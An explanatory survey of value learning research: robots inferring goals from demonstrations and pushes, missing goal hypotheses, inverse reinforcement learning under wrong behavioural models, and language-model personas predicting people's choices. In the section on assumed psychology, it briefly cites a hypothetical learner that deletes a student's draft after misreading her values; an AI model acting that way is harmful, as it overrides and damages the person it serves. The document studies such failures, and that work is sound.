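Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot spread its probability roughly evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

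The test failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Ben's shopping has the same problem, because a goal on the list fits so well that the list seems complete.

The robot made the opposite mistake when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table at once and stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a rather poor attempt at any goal, even though the right one was on the list. The robot clearly identified the goal only when it combined all twelve demonstrations.

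People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves, which leaves no time for the full calculation. For this case, Bobu and colleagues compared the person's push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ measures how much people mind the effort of pushing. Suppose the robot knows only about height, and a downward push of strength 3 would have lowered the cup as far as the person's push did. If the person pushed with strength 3.1, the difference in brackets is 9.61 − 9 = 0.61. If they pushed with strength 5, mostly sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, and the estimate of β is about 26 times lower, because someone who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push that way.

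The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows about, and learns in proportion:

new weights = old weights − step size × P(correction is explained) × change in features

Ordinary methods in effect set the probability to 1, so they learn something from every push. To work out the conversion, the researchers recorded corrections from 12 other people and told each one which feature to change. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew about that feature. When it didn't, the pushes still changed the features it did know about, so an ordinary method would have learned something false.

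In the final experiment, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot sometimes had the relevant feature and sometimes lacked it, and each person tried both the ordinary method and the new one without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's movements significantly closer to those the researchers had asked people to teach, and its weights shifted less. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well.

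Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot any better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that disregards a correction about the angle of a cup still holds the cup at the wrong angle. A robot that notices no goal fits can avoid learning a wrong one, but it still doesn't know what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues mention that the robot could also stop and ask.

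The experiments used simple movements and very few features, and the researchers expect the test to get harder with richer lists, where some hypothesis will fit almost anything a person does. A richer list is more likely to contain the real goal, but it makes it harder for the learner to notice when the goal is missing. Bobu and colleagues think only more, and more varied, evidence can help. A low β can also mean that the list contains the real goal but the assumed model of how people choose is wrong, and their method can't distinguish this from a missing goal.

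### Settling for "closer to the truth"

Theo Kuipers, a philosopher of science, proposed instead that when one explanation is better than its rivals, we should infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This weaker conclusion doesn't require the true explanation to be among those considered.

Bayesian learners can draw a similar conclusion, because the odds between two hypotheses don't depend on what else is on the list. After Ben's first can, "misread the label" is 1.8 times as probable as "wants anchovies". If the machine adds an explanation involving the neighbour and lowers the probability of every other explanation by the same proportion, the ratio stays at 1.8.

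Which hypothesis counts as closer to the truth depends on what the value learner will use it for. Suppose Ben likes tuna but buys anchovies for his neighbour. "Ben likes anchovies" is closer to the truth than "Ben wants tuna" if the learner is predicting what he will buy next, but much further from it if the learner is cooking his dinner.

Machines also have to act, and knowing which explanation is better than the others may not be enough for that. Dellsén gives the example of climate policy, which rests on the conviction that human activity is almost certainly warming the planet, not just that this theory is better than its current rivals. Likewise, a machine deciding whether to fetch a can without asking needs to know whether it is more than 93% sure, and it can't work that out from the odds between two listed explanations.

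In his 2017 paper, Dellsén favours another modest conclusion, partly inspired by Peirce. On this view, people should adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis and use it to guide further investigation. A machine could do this safely whenever a test is easy and low-risk. For example, it could offer Ben an anchovy and see whether he eats it, but it would need more than a working hypothesis to justify a serious step such as selling his house.

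### Guessing a word from a few blocks

None of these repairs adds the missing goal to the list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people come up with candidate goals. They used Block Words, the block-spelling game from the earlier tests of goal inference. Earlier versions gave observers 5 to 20 words to choose from. In this one, the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks.

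The researchers' model first proposes words that would complete what is already on the table, using statistics about which letters tend to follow which. It then calculates how sensible the person's moves would be if each word were the goal, and drops the words that fit badly. For example, if somebody puts I on top of a tower of N and K, the model proposes "pink". If they then put T on the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take the T off again to use the P. A model that used only letter statistics would keep proposing "pink", since it still completes the tower.

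The model gives each proposed goal g a weight:

weight of g = P(g and the actions so far) / Q(g | the latest move)

The numerator is the goal's prior multiplied by how well the goal explains the actions. The denominator, Q, is how likely the model is to propose the goal. Suppose two words have the same prior and explain the moves equally well, but the model proposes one three times as often. That word gets a third of the other's weight each time, so on average neither has an advantage. After each move, the model keeps only a few goals, such as two or ten, and proposes some new ones.

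One hundred people each played 8 of the 16 rounds, so 50 people saw each round. They could add and remove guesses during the stacking, and earned more for a correct guess if they listed fewer words. The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 sets of answers, mostly because participants had added guesses without removing any. They then measured how much each model's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

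| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Propose words, then filter them | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Propose words without filtering | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the proposal step to match people's guesses, while exact inference has no equivalent step to tune. Some individual rounds are more informative because they included moves that made an obvious guess irrational, such as placing the T on top of the P. In those rounds, people and the full model were both considerably more accurate than the model without a filter, which suggests that people consider whether a goal would explain the moves.

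Other rounds were garden paths, in which the first few moves suggested one word but were preparation for another. Partway through one, both people and the full model favoured "atom" and "custom". Exact inference considers every word from the start, so it should avoid such mistakes. The model matched people best when it kept only two goals at a time, and it made fewer of these errors when it kept more. People held on to their mistaken guesses even longer than the model did.

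For a value learner, finding the right goal matters more than making the same mistakes as people. On average, the full model gave the correct word a probability of only 15 to 18%. That isn't bad in the middle of a round with hundreds of possible words, but it is far from knowing what somebody is trying to do. The models also matched people much less well when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the raw frequencies of words in ordinary text as the prior, because people thought a broader range of words likely in a word game. A machine that judged how common a goal is by how often people write about it could go wrong in a similar way.

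The experiment shows that a learner can search a long list without checking every entry. It can't show how a learner would find a goal that isn't on the list, such as stacking the blocks as high as possible, because every goal was an English word and everyone knew this. The model also proposes only words that its letter statistics can produce. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to get similar statistics for everyday goals from language models, which could suggest what somebody who has just boiled a kettle is likely to do next.

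A learner would also need to know when to look for new goals. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a richer set of hypotheses when it has very low confidence in all its current ones. That would have helped with the tilted cup, but not with Ben's shopping, where "he likes anchovies" fits every can he has bought.

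## How wrong the assumed psychology can be before the inference fails

When no goal on a robot's list fits what somebody does, the list may be incomplete, or the robot may be wrong about how people turn goals into choices. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the same problem in physics in 1906. He argued that scientists can't test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions, for example about their instruments, to predict anything from it. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false.

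Astronomers met this problem in the 1840s, when Uranus wasn't where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet, but it didn't exist, and this time the theory of gravity was wrong.

A goal predicts a choice only when combined with a behavioural model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This counts against "the student wanted to finish on time" only if we assume that students are good at estimating how long papers take. A learner that instead blamed the missed deadline on impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing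 through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine it deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Any behavioural model simple enough to write down will get some human behaviour wrong. Using such a model to infer values therefore requires knowing which errors are harmless.

### Harmless mistakes

Suppose a person has rewards R and really chooses by planner q, but the learner assumes planner p. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R̂ that satisfies

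p(R̂) = q(R)

The equation means that R̂ would produce the same behaviour under the assumed psychology, p, as R produces under the real one, q. Skalse and Abate call p robust to this mistake if every R̂ that satisfies the equation is close enough to R, whatever R is. They also require that p can account for any behaviour q produces, and that the learner would get close enough to R if p were correct.

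They use two standards for whether R̂ is close enough to R. The strict one requires both to rank all policies in the same order, while the looser one requires only that they agree on which policies are best. Most of the exact results below come from Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

By the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong reliability parameter and nothing else. Suppose a walker at a fork likes left better by 1 and chooses with α = 2, so they go left 88% of the time. A learner that assumes α = 1 concludes that they like left better by 2. It has doubled the walker's rewards, but this doesn't change which policies are better than which. (It would matter if the machine compared the walker with somebody else, because it would think the more reliable chooser cared more.)

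The parameter must also be the same in every situation. Suppose Ben prefers tuna to anchovies by 2 and the train to the bus by 1. He shops carelessly, with α = 1, but plans his journeys carefully, with α = 3. A learner that assumes α = 1 throughout correctly infers his preference for tuna but concludes that he prefers the train by 3. If it can give him only one of the two, it will choose the train, although he cares more about the tuna.

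This mistake is harmless by the looser standard, since the learner still knows that tuna and the train would be best. By that standard, the Boltzmann model works for any psychology in which people take each available action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. This includes people who are careless in many ways, but not people who usually do the wrong thing, such as a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day.

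If a learner assumes that people choose perfectly, any error in that assumption makes the inference fail by either standard, except perhaps in trivially small problems. The learner treats whatever the person does as best, so it forms a false belief about what is best whenever the person chooses imperfectly. By the strict standard, the maximum causal entropy model does about as well as the Boltzmann model. The inference still works if the model's randomness parameter has the wrong value, but not if the model is wrong in any other way.

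### Misjudging how people discount the future

All these models include a discount factor γ, and Skalse and Abate note that researchers in reinforcement learning usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose Miriam can have a coffee today or a cake in two weeks. The coffee is worth 6 to her and the cake 10, but each day of waiting reduces the value of a reward by 10%, so γ = 0.9 per day. The cake is currently worth

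10 × 0.9¹⁴ = 2.29

and she usually takes the coffee. A learner that knows what coffee is worth to her can work out the 2.29 from how often she does so. But if it assumes γ = 0.95, it will calculate that the cake itself is worth

2.29 / 0.95¹⁴ = 4.69

That is less than 6, so if both are available today, it will bring her coffee when she would rather have cake.

A more accurate γ helps in this case, but any error in γ, however small, can lead to a large mistake in some cases. Suppose somebody borrows £990 and repays £1,000 a month later, and each pound is worth 1 to them. If their monthly γ is 0.98, the loan is worth 990 − 980 = 10, so they take it. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 calculates that the loan is worth nothing, and may conclude that they get 10 from the act of borrowing. If the loan were a hundred times larger, the error would be 1,000. Skalse and Abate give a similar three-state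 example, in which a large reward at one step and a large penalty at the next cancel out under one discount factor but not under another.

To measure how bad such errors can get, they needed a better scale than the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Doubling every reward moves the list a long way without changing which policies are better, while two lists of tiny rewards can be close together and recommend opposite things. They therefore remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies, rescale both lists to the same length, and halve the distance that remains:

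d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the list after those adjustments. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite ways. If the learner's γ is even slightly wrong, and the person's actions make some difference to what happens next, an error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed for any of the standard models. Skalse and Abate consider 0.5 a very large error.

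### Misjudging what people believe

The same result holds for mistakes about how the world responds to actions. The learner may be wrong about the world, or the person may be wrong without the learner knowing. For example, if a man buys a scratch card every week because he overestimates his chances, a learner that assumes he knows the odds may conclude that he enjoys scratching cards. Small errors can matter too. If he overestimates his chance of winning £10 million by one in a million, he will overvalue the card by £10.

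A learner could treat his beliefs as unknown, as Bayesian theory of mind does. But Wei and colleagues, whose method does this, point out that a high reward and a falsely optimistic belief can make an action look equally attractive. They deal with this by using a prior that favours accurate beliefs:

P(beliefs and rewards) ∝ exp(λ × how well the beliefs predict what happened)

The second factor is the total log-probability that those beliefs assign to the recorded events. With a large λ, the learner assumes that the man knows the odds and concludes that he likes the cards. With a small λ, it allows that he may be too hopeful. Someone must choose λ, and that choice is an assumption about the man's psychology.

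### Small errors in predicted behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a behavioural model that is nearly right about what people do can still be far wrong about what they want. A model avoids this problem only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards meets that condition, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

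At the fork, a walker who prefers left by 0.02 goes left 50.5% of the time, and one who prefers right by 0.02 goes left 49.5% of the time, so a habit that shifts behaviour by one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Even without such a habit, it would take tens of thousands of walks to tell the two walkers apart with reasonable confidence.

These walkers may hardly care which way they go, but people who care a great deal and choose badly can behave the same way. If α is 0.01, someone who likes left better by 2 also goes left 50.5% of the time. Choosing a pension may be like this for many people, since the stakes are high but their choices are only loosely related to what would suit them. The theorem's proof depends on rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice. However, the theorem still applies if every reward function must have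 some minimum size, since a learner can add large shaping bonuses that have no effect on behaviour.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems concern guarantees, so a model fails the test if any reward function that fits the behaviour is badly wrong, even one that a learner would rarely choose. They also assume unlimited data, and they don't give the average error of any particular learner on any particular group of people.

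Skalse and Abate consider several ways of weakening the test. Assuming that people's values are of some convenient kind doesn't help, because for every true reward function there is a badly wrong one that a learner with a slightly wrong γ can't rule out. Giving the learner a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as taking the simplest, doesn't help with the exact results either. Restricting both the person's rewards and the learner's hypotheses to the same limited set can help. For example, the ambiguity behind the discounting result disappears if everybody gets a reward from exactly one step they could take, though that is a strong assumption. Skalse and Abate suggest that a milder restriction, such as to simple or sparse rewards, could give guarantees that hold with high probability, but they leave most of that work to others.

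All three standard models also leave out some of the best-known facts about human choice. They assume exponential discounting and no special dislike of losses, but behavioural scientists have plenty of evidence that people discount hyperbolically and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much such mistakes matter in ordinary cases.

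### Misjudging what the options were

Every behavioural model assumes something about what else a person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) that some errors in this assumption do no harm on average, while others can lead a robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

Suppose Ben likes tuna better than anchovies by 1, but the shop has run out of tuna, so he buys anchovies. A learner that assumes tuna was available makes the same mistake it made with the walker's habitual left turns. If it starts with even odds and assumes α = 1, after five such trips it assigns a probability of more than 99% to Ben preferring anchovies.

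Overlooking an option does less damage in this example. If the shop had tuna, anchovies and sardines, and the learner overlooked the tuna, it would still correctly take Ben's purchase as evidence that he prefers anchovies to sardines. It would fail to learn anything about tuna. This suggests that a value learner should be careful about assuming people had options when it isn't sure they did. An option that someone doesn't know about is effectively unavailable to them, so the learner needs to know what people noticed as well as what was on the shelf.

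### When irrational choices tell a learner more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested a range of biases from behavioural psychology in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*. A learner that wrongly treated a biased person's mistakes as random noise could make such large errors that it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. According to Skalse and Abate, the experiments showed that the error can shrink as the behavioural model becomes more accurate. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner with the right model could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

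A learner that assumes the wrong psychology can misjudge what someone values. Alice set off for a vegetarian café but gave in to a doughnut shop on the way. Doughnuts are worth 6 to her. A learner that assumes she is rational and patient will conclude that the café is worth less than 6, since she stopped for doughnuts. A learner that knows how impatient she is can work out that the café is worth between 9 and 18, because she set out for it and then gave in. If she were perfectly rational and patient and walked straight to the café, a learner could conclude only that it was worth more than 6.

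The extra information is only as accurate as the model of her impatience. The range of 9 to 18 assumes that her impatience parameter k is 1 per minute. If k is really 2, the café could be worth anything from about 9.4 to 30. The learner would still be right that she prefers the café, but it could badly underestimate how much she prefers it.

### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could pick up biases from data, without anyone specifying them. They generated random mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty, and simulated people moving through them. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some took long routes to avoid temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping off course. They also included a perfect planner, and made a second version of each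 of the six that chose with Boltzmann noise.

One learner had 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards. It trained a neural network on them to plan the way the simulated person did, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other mazes. A second learner had no examples with known rewards. Its network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, and the learner then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the person's behaviour. For comparison, two more learners used the same kind of network with a fixed assumption, one that people choose perfectly and the other that they follow the Boltzmann formula.

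The researchers scored each learner by planning with its inferred rewards and measuring how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned, in per cent:

| Simulated person | Assumes perfect choice | Assumes Boltzmann choice | Learns biases, some rewards known | Learns biases, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
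| Perfect planner, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all twelve kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network only approximated planning, which lowered the scores. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation for a near-perfect planner, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98.1%. They concluded that using a network reduced performance by much more than learning the biases improved it.

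The exact calculation also did well on people whose psychology it got wrong. Without noise, it scored between 96% and 99% on four of the five biased kinds and 87.5% on the fifth, which looked only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues suggest that the network got similar results because a learner that assumes perfect choice can still identify the best square if the person eventually reaches it, however odd the route. Random noise did far more damage, cutting the exact calculation's score to 8.7% on the noisy version of the perfect planner. Even with simulated people in a small maze, the harm from assuming a false psychology can range from slight to severe, depending on the setting.

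The second learner depended heavily on starting from a perfect planner. Without that start, it earned an average of 2.6% of the possible reward, because it couldn't distinguish a person's rewards from their reverse. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers kept the rewards and moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. The exact method, which had found the rewards almost perfectly, predicted only 25.7%. This is partly because several moves in a maze are often equally good, so a learner can identify the goal and still predict the wrong move. But these results are a reason not to choose a behavioural model purely by how well it predicts what people do.

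### Richer psychology or less trust

Researchers can make the assumed psychology more realistic, as Evans and colleagues did by adding temptation. Chan and colleagues' results are the best argument for this approach, but every added bias gives the learner another way to explain away a choice. A model that allows for impatience, false hopes and overlooked options can explain almost any purchase as a mistake, which makes the purchase weak evidence of what the person wants. The learner can't infer both the planner and the rewards without some further assumption, so adding flexibility eventually makes the inference worse.

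The alternative is to keep the model simple and trust it less. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking the rewards it produces, combining it with other sources of information, and planning for the possibility that the rewards are wrong. A learner could follow some of this advice by repeating its inference under several discount factors and acting without asking only where the answers agree. In Miriam's case, 0.9 and 0.95 lead to different orders, so the machine would ask her whether she wants coffee or cake. This approach is safer but makes the machine less useful, and it protects her only if one of the discount factors tried is close to her own.

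The two approaches are compatible, and which deserves more effort depends on what independent evidence there is about people's psychology. Scientists faced with Duhem's problem often test an auxiliary assumption separately, as when they check a telescope on a distant building before pointing it at a planet. A value learner can similarly study how people choose when their goals are already known. Shah and colleagues' first learner did this, and it had the higher average score of the two that learned biases. If a bias shows up reliably in such tests, that is a reason to include it in the learner's model, and the reason doesn't depend on the choice being explained.

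This works only if people plan in the same way when we don't know their goals. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, a student who badly underestimates how long a paper will take may accurately predict how long it takes to cycle to the library.

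## Whether explanations written by language models predict people's further choices

A learner can test for a bias or a goal only if somebody has thought of it. The programs described so far took their goals from lists, features or rules that researchers had written. A language model can propose goals in ordinary words, and its training text describes far more of them than any researcher could list. If someone asked it why Ben might buy anchovies when he hates them, its answer would probably include the neighbour. It could miss the real reason, though, so the bad-lot objection still applies. Language models also add a new problem, because one that can produce a reason for anything can easily produce a plausible but wrong one.

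### A persona for either answer

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used the kind of data that developers train reward models on, which consists of a prompt, the answer people chose and the answer they rejected. A language model is given all three and writes a one-sentence description, or persona, of a user who would prefer one of the answers. In one example, somebody asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people chose a direct answer, which would suit a user who values simplicity. The rejected answer also covered packaging, so it would suit a more practical user. The paper calls for "an abductive view of preferences", which means considering why, when and for whom an answer is better.

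To check the personas, the researchers showed GPT-4o the prompt, both answers and a persona, and asked which answer the user it described would prefer. With personas written by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the best open model they tried, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with those of three PhD students 90% of the time. The Llama model's success rate was only six percentage points lower for rejected answers than for chosen ones. The students found both kinds of persona plausible, though they expected fewer real users to fit the personas for rejected answers.

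This shows that the model is good at describing who might like an answer, but not that it can identify why anyone did. GPT-4o saw the same two answers that the model had used to write the persona, so "Likes concise answers" would pass the test whenever the intended answer was the shorter one, even though it does little more than redescribe the choice. The model would also have explained the opposite choice nearly as well, so finding a good explanation is little evidence that the explanation is true. For example, it could attribute Ben'saste for anchovies to a liking for strong flavours, but if he had taken the tuna, it could have said he likes mild ones. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack ground truth", because many personas can explain the same preference. Someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity.

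The personas were still useful for training. The researchers trained a small Llama model to produce the chosen answer from a prompt and a persona, and compared it with one trained on the same data without personas. Both models received a persona during the test. A judge model rated the persona-trained model's answers better tailored to the persona in 46% of comparisons and worse in 27%, though its judgments agreed with those of two of the researchers only 62% of the time. Eight students then wrote 144 personas and rated both models' answers. They rated the persona-trained model significantly better at adapting to their personas on questions from one dataset, but only slightly better on questions from the other. So a model can learn to follow a description of a user, but because the students wrote these descriptions themselves, the test doesn't show that a machine could have inferred them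 from the students' choices.

Changing one thing at a time can help show which reason was behind a preference. If the user still prefers "Pizza" without the exclamation mark, enthusiasm probably wasn't the reason. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model propose reasons for a reward model's preferences, each narrow enough to add or remove with a small edit to an answer. These tests are easier to run on a reward model than on a person, because people get bored and remember the previous question.

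### Leaving the arithmetic to Bayes' rule

Another way is to compare several explanations by how probable the person's actions would be under each. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, the language model proposes hypotheses about what someone wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.

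In one test, which resembles the food truck example, somebody walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, ignores an open Mexican one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The best of the 20 hypotheses is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave this hypothesis a probability of 1.2%. When GPT-4o only estimated the likelihoods and code calculated the probability from them, the result was 48.4%. The model could evidently judge the separate steps but failed to combine them.

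The method also did well on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching a home for an object. With GPT-4, it identified the person's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for humans. When the person had a false belief, it scored 47%, only slightly better than the 43% for GPT-4 alone. In a less artificial test, a simulated office worker who liked Thai and Indian food ate something else at three meals out of four, because she was ill or had little choice. The method gave those two preferences a combined probability of 37%. The language model alone gave them 5% and mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food.

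In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses the description and pictures of a scene to write a small program that states what each action does and what the person might want or believe. A separate inverse planner then calculates how probable each desire and belief is. On the original food-truck scenes, the results correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 for desires and 0.80 for beliefs, compared with 0.45 and 0.52 for OpenAI's o3 without a planner. When the smaller language model answered from its own program without the planner, its correlations fell to 0.19 and 0.03.

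Baker and colleagues' hand-built model had scored 0.91 and 0.78 on these scenes, so the automatic version did worse on desires but didn't need an expert to build it. In mazes with keys and locked doors, o3 did about as well as the full system, except when one key could open several doors. These numbers measure agreement with people, not accuracy, as in Baker and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also let the language model decide what to include. It proposes the hidden variables that matter, such as a goal or a belief, a few hypotheses for each, and the probabilities that connect them. Bayes' rule combines these into an answer. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another variable or looks further back in the story. Over five benchmarks it was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was using. It scores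 each model M of the person on a question q by

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α|M|

where X is what the system has observed, H is the entropy of the answer (how uncertain it is), |M| is the number of hidden variables and α sets the penalty for each one. This score rewards certainty, which isn't the same as being right. With the earlier numbers for Ben's first can, a model that leaves out misread labels gives a 67% probability that he wants anchovies. A model that includes them gives a 69% probability that he wants tuna. The two are almost equally certain, so the score hardly distinguishes between them, although they lead to opposite answers.

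*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called thought tracing. A language model writes four hypotheses about what a person is thinking, revises them after each action, and rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The algorithm turns the ratings into weights and replaces hypotheses that have become improbable with copies of more probable ones.

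Thought tracing made all four models tested more accurate on MMToM-QA's questions about beliefs than when they answered directly, but less accurate on its questions about goals. In one case, accuracy on goals fell from 43% to 28%. Kim and colleagues found a common mistake behind this drop. When a person kept coming across an object and left it alone, the models tended to infer that the person was looking for it, although this behavior suggests the opposite. Reasoning step by step after the tracing helped, but two of the four models still did worse on goals than with step-by-step reasoning alone. These errors matter for value learning because it depends on inferring goals correctly.

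Robotics researchers use similar methods. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a program called GOOD, which keeps probabilities for goals written in words. A language model simulates a user with each goal to test how well that goal fits the conversation, and the program adds and drops goals as the conversation continues. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the person did.

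Language models can also infer many of a person's goals without a separate calculation. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked models to name all of a person's goals when a robot knew only some of them. In one planning problem, a Qwen model named 75% of the hidden goals, though missing even one goal makes the whole answer wrong.

These studies mainly compare their systems with other ways of using language models, and most of their questions are about a single short episode. Learning values from explanations requires knowing whether an explanation of someone's past choices predicts their later ones, and whether it does so better than a preference model fitted directly to choices.

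### Predicting choices the learner hasn't seen

*SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people who had compared chatbots' answers. Some came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge two anonymous chatbots, and the rest from PRISM, a study focused on values and controversial subjects. The typical person had made 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena or 22 in PRISM.

A language model first guesses why a person preferred each answer, and the program discards any guess that led the model to pick the answer the person didn't prefer. It keeps the set of guesses that best predicts some of the person's other choices, and the model writes a persona from them. The program also selects a few informative examples of past choices. Finally, a language model acting as a judge predicts choices it has not seen. The table gives the percentage it got right with a 70-billion-parameter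 Llama. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that knows nothing about the person | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Judge with a persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge with examples of past choices | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Judge with a persona and examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Reward model fitted to many people's choices | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| The same reward model with personas | 72.2 | 64.0 |

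The margins of error are about four or five percentage points for Chatbot Arena and one or two for PRISM. A persona alone did not help this judge, though it may have helped a smaller one on Chatbot Arena, where the smaller judge's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%. The larger judge's improvement came from the examples. Each example included the model's reasoning about why the person made that choice, so explanations may have contributed to the improvement.

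The fitted reward model did best, but it had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, mostly by other people, while the judge had a handful from one person. Ryan and colleagues also kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed, which probably made the test harder for judges than for reward models. Even so, a reward model with no description of the person predicted that person's choices better than a judge that had one, and adding a persona improved the reward model by less than a point.

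A fairer comparison is with fitted models that adapt to each person from a few choices. On Chatbot Arena, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge given a persona and examples predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with 55 to 57% for three such models. On PRISM, the judge predicted 55% correctly, behind two of the three.

The personas may be too general to help much. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and the researchers asked another language model whether each persona strongly matched the statement of the participant it described. With the largest model's personas, it found a match 56% of the time. When the researchers paired personas with random people's statements, it still found a match 46 or 47% of the time.

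Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, repeated the comparison on people and conversations absent from the training data. On PRISM, a judge given no information about the person was right 56.3% of the time. Personas from SynthesizeMe raised this to about 57%, and those from Balepur and colleagues' method gave 54 or 57%, depending on which model wrote them. EpiPersona reached 59.4%. On Chatbot Arena, the judge was right 64.4% of the time with no information about the person, about 64 or 65% with SynthesizeMe, 62 or 63% with Balepur and colleagues' method, and 66.1% with EpiPersona. These Chatbot Arena figures have margins of error of about four points.

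EpiPersona turns a person's past choices into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest code in a codebook shared by everyone. A language model then uses these codes to describe in words what the person will want in the current conversation. Replacing the codes with a written summary lowered accuracy on PRISM to 57.5% or less. A second version of EpiPersona, which scores each answer without a description, was 59 to 60% accurate on PRISM. Putting the preference into words therefore gave no clear advantage over scoring the answers directly.

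The fitted models' results also vary a great deal. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report 57% on PRISM for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while Ryan and colleagues got 64% with a Llama of that size, perhaps because they trained it on the full, unfiltered data. Whether explanations beat fitted models thus depends partly on how much data the fitted model has. On this evidence, written personas don't beat a well-trained fitted model.

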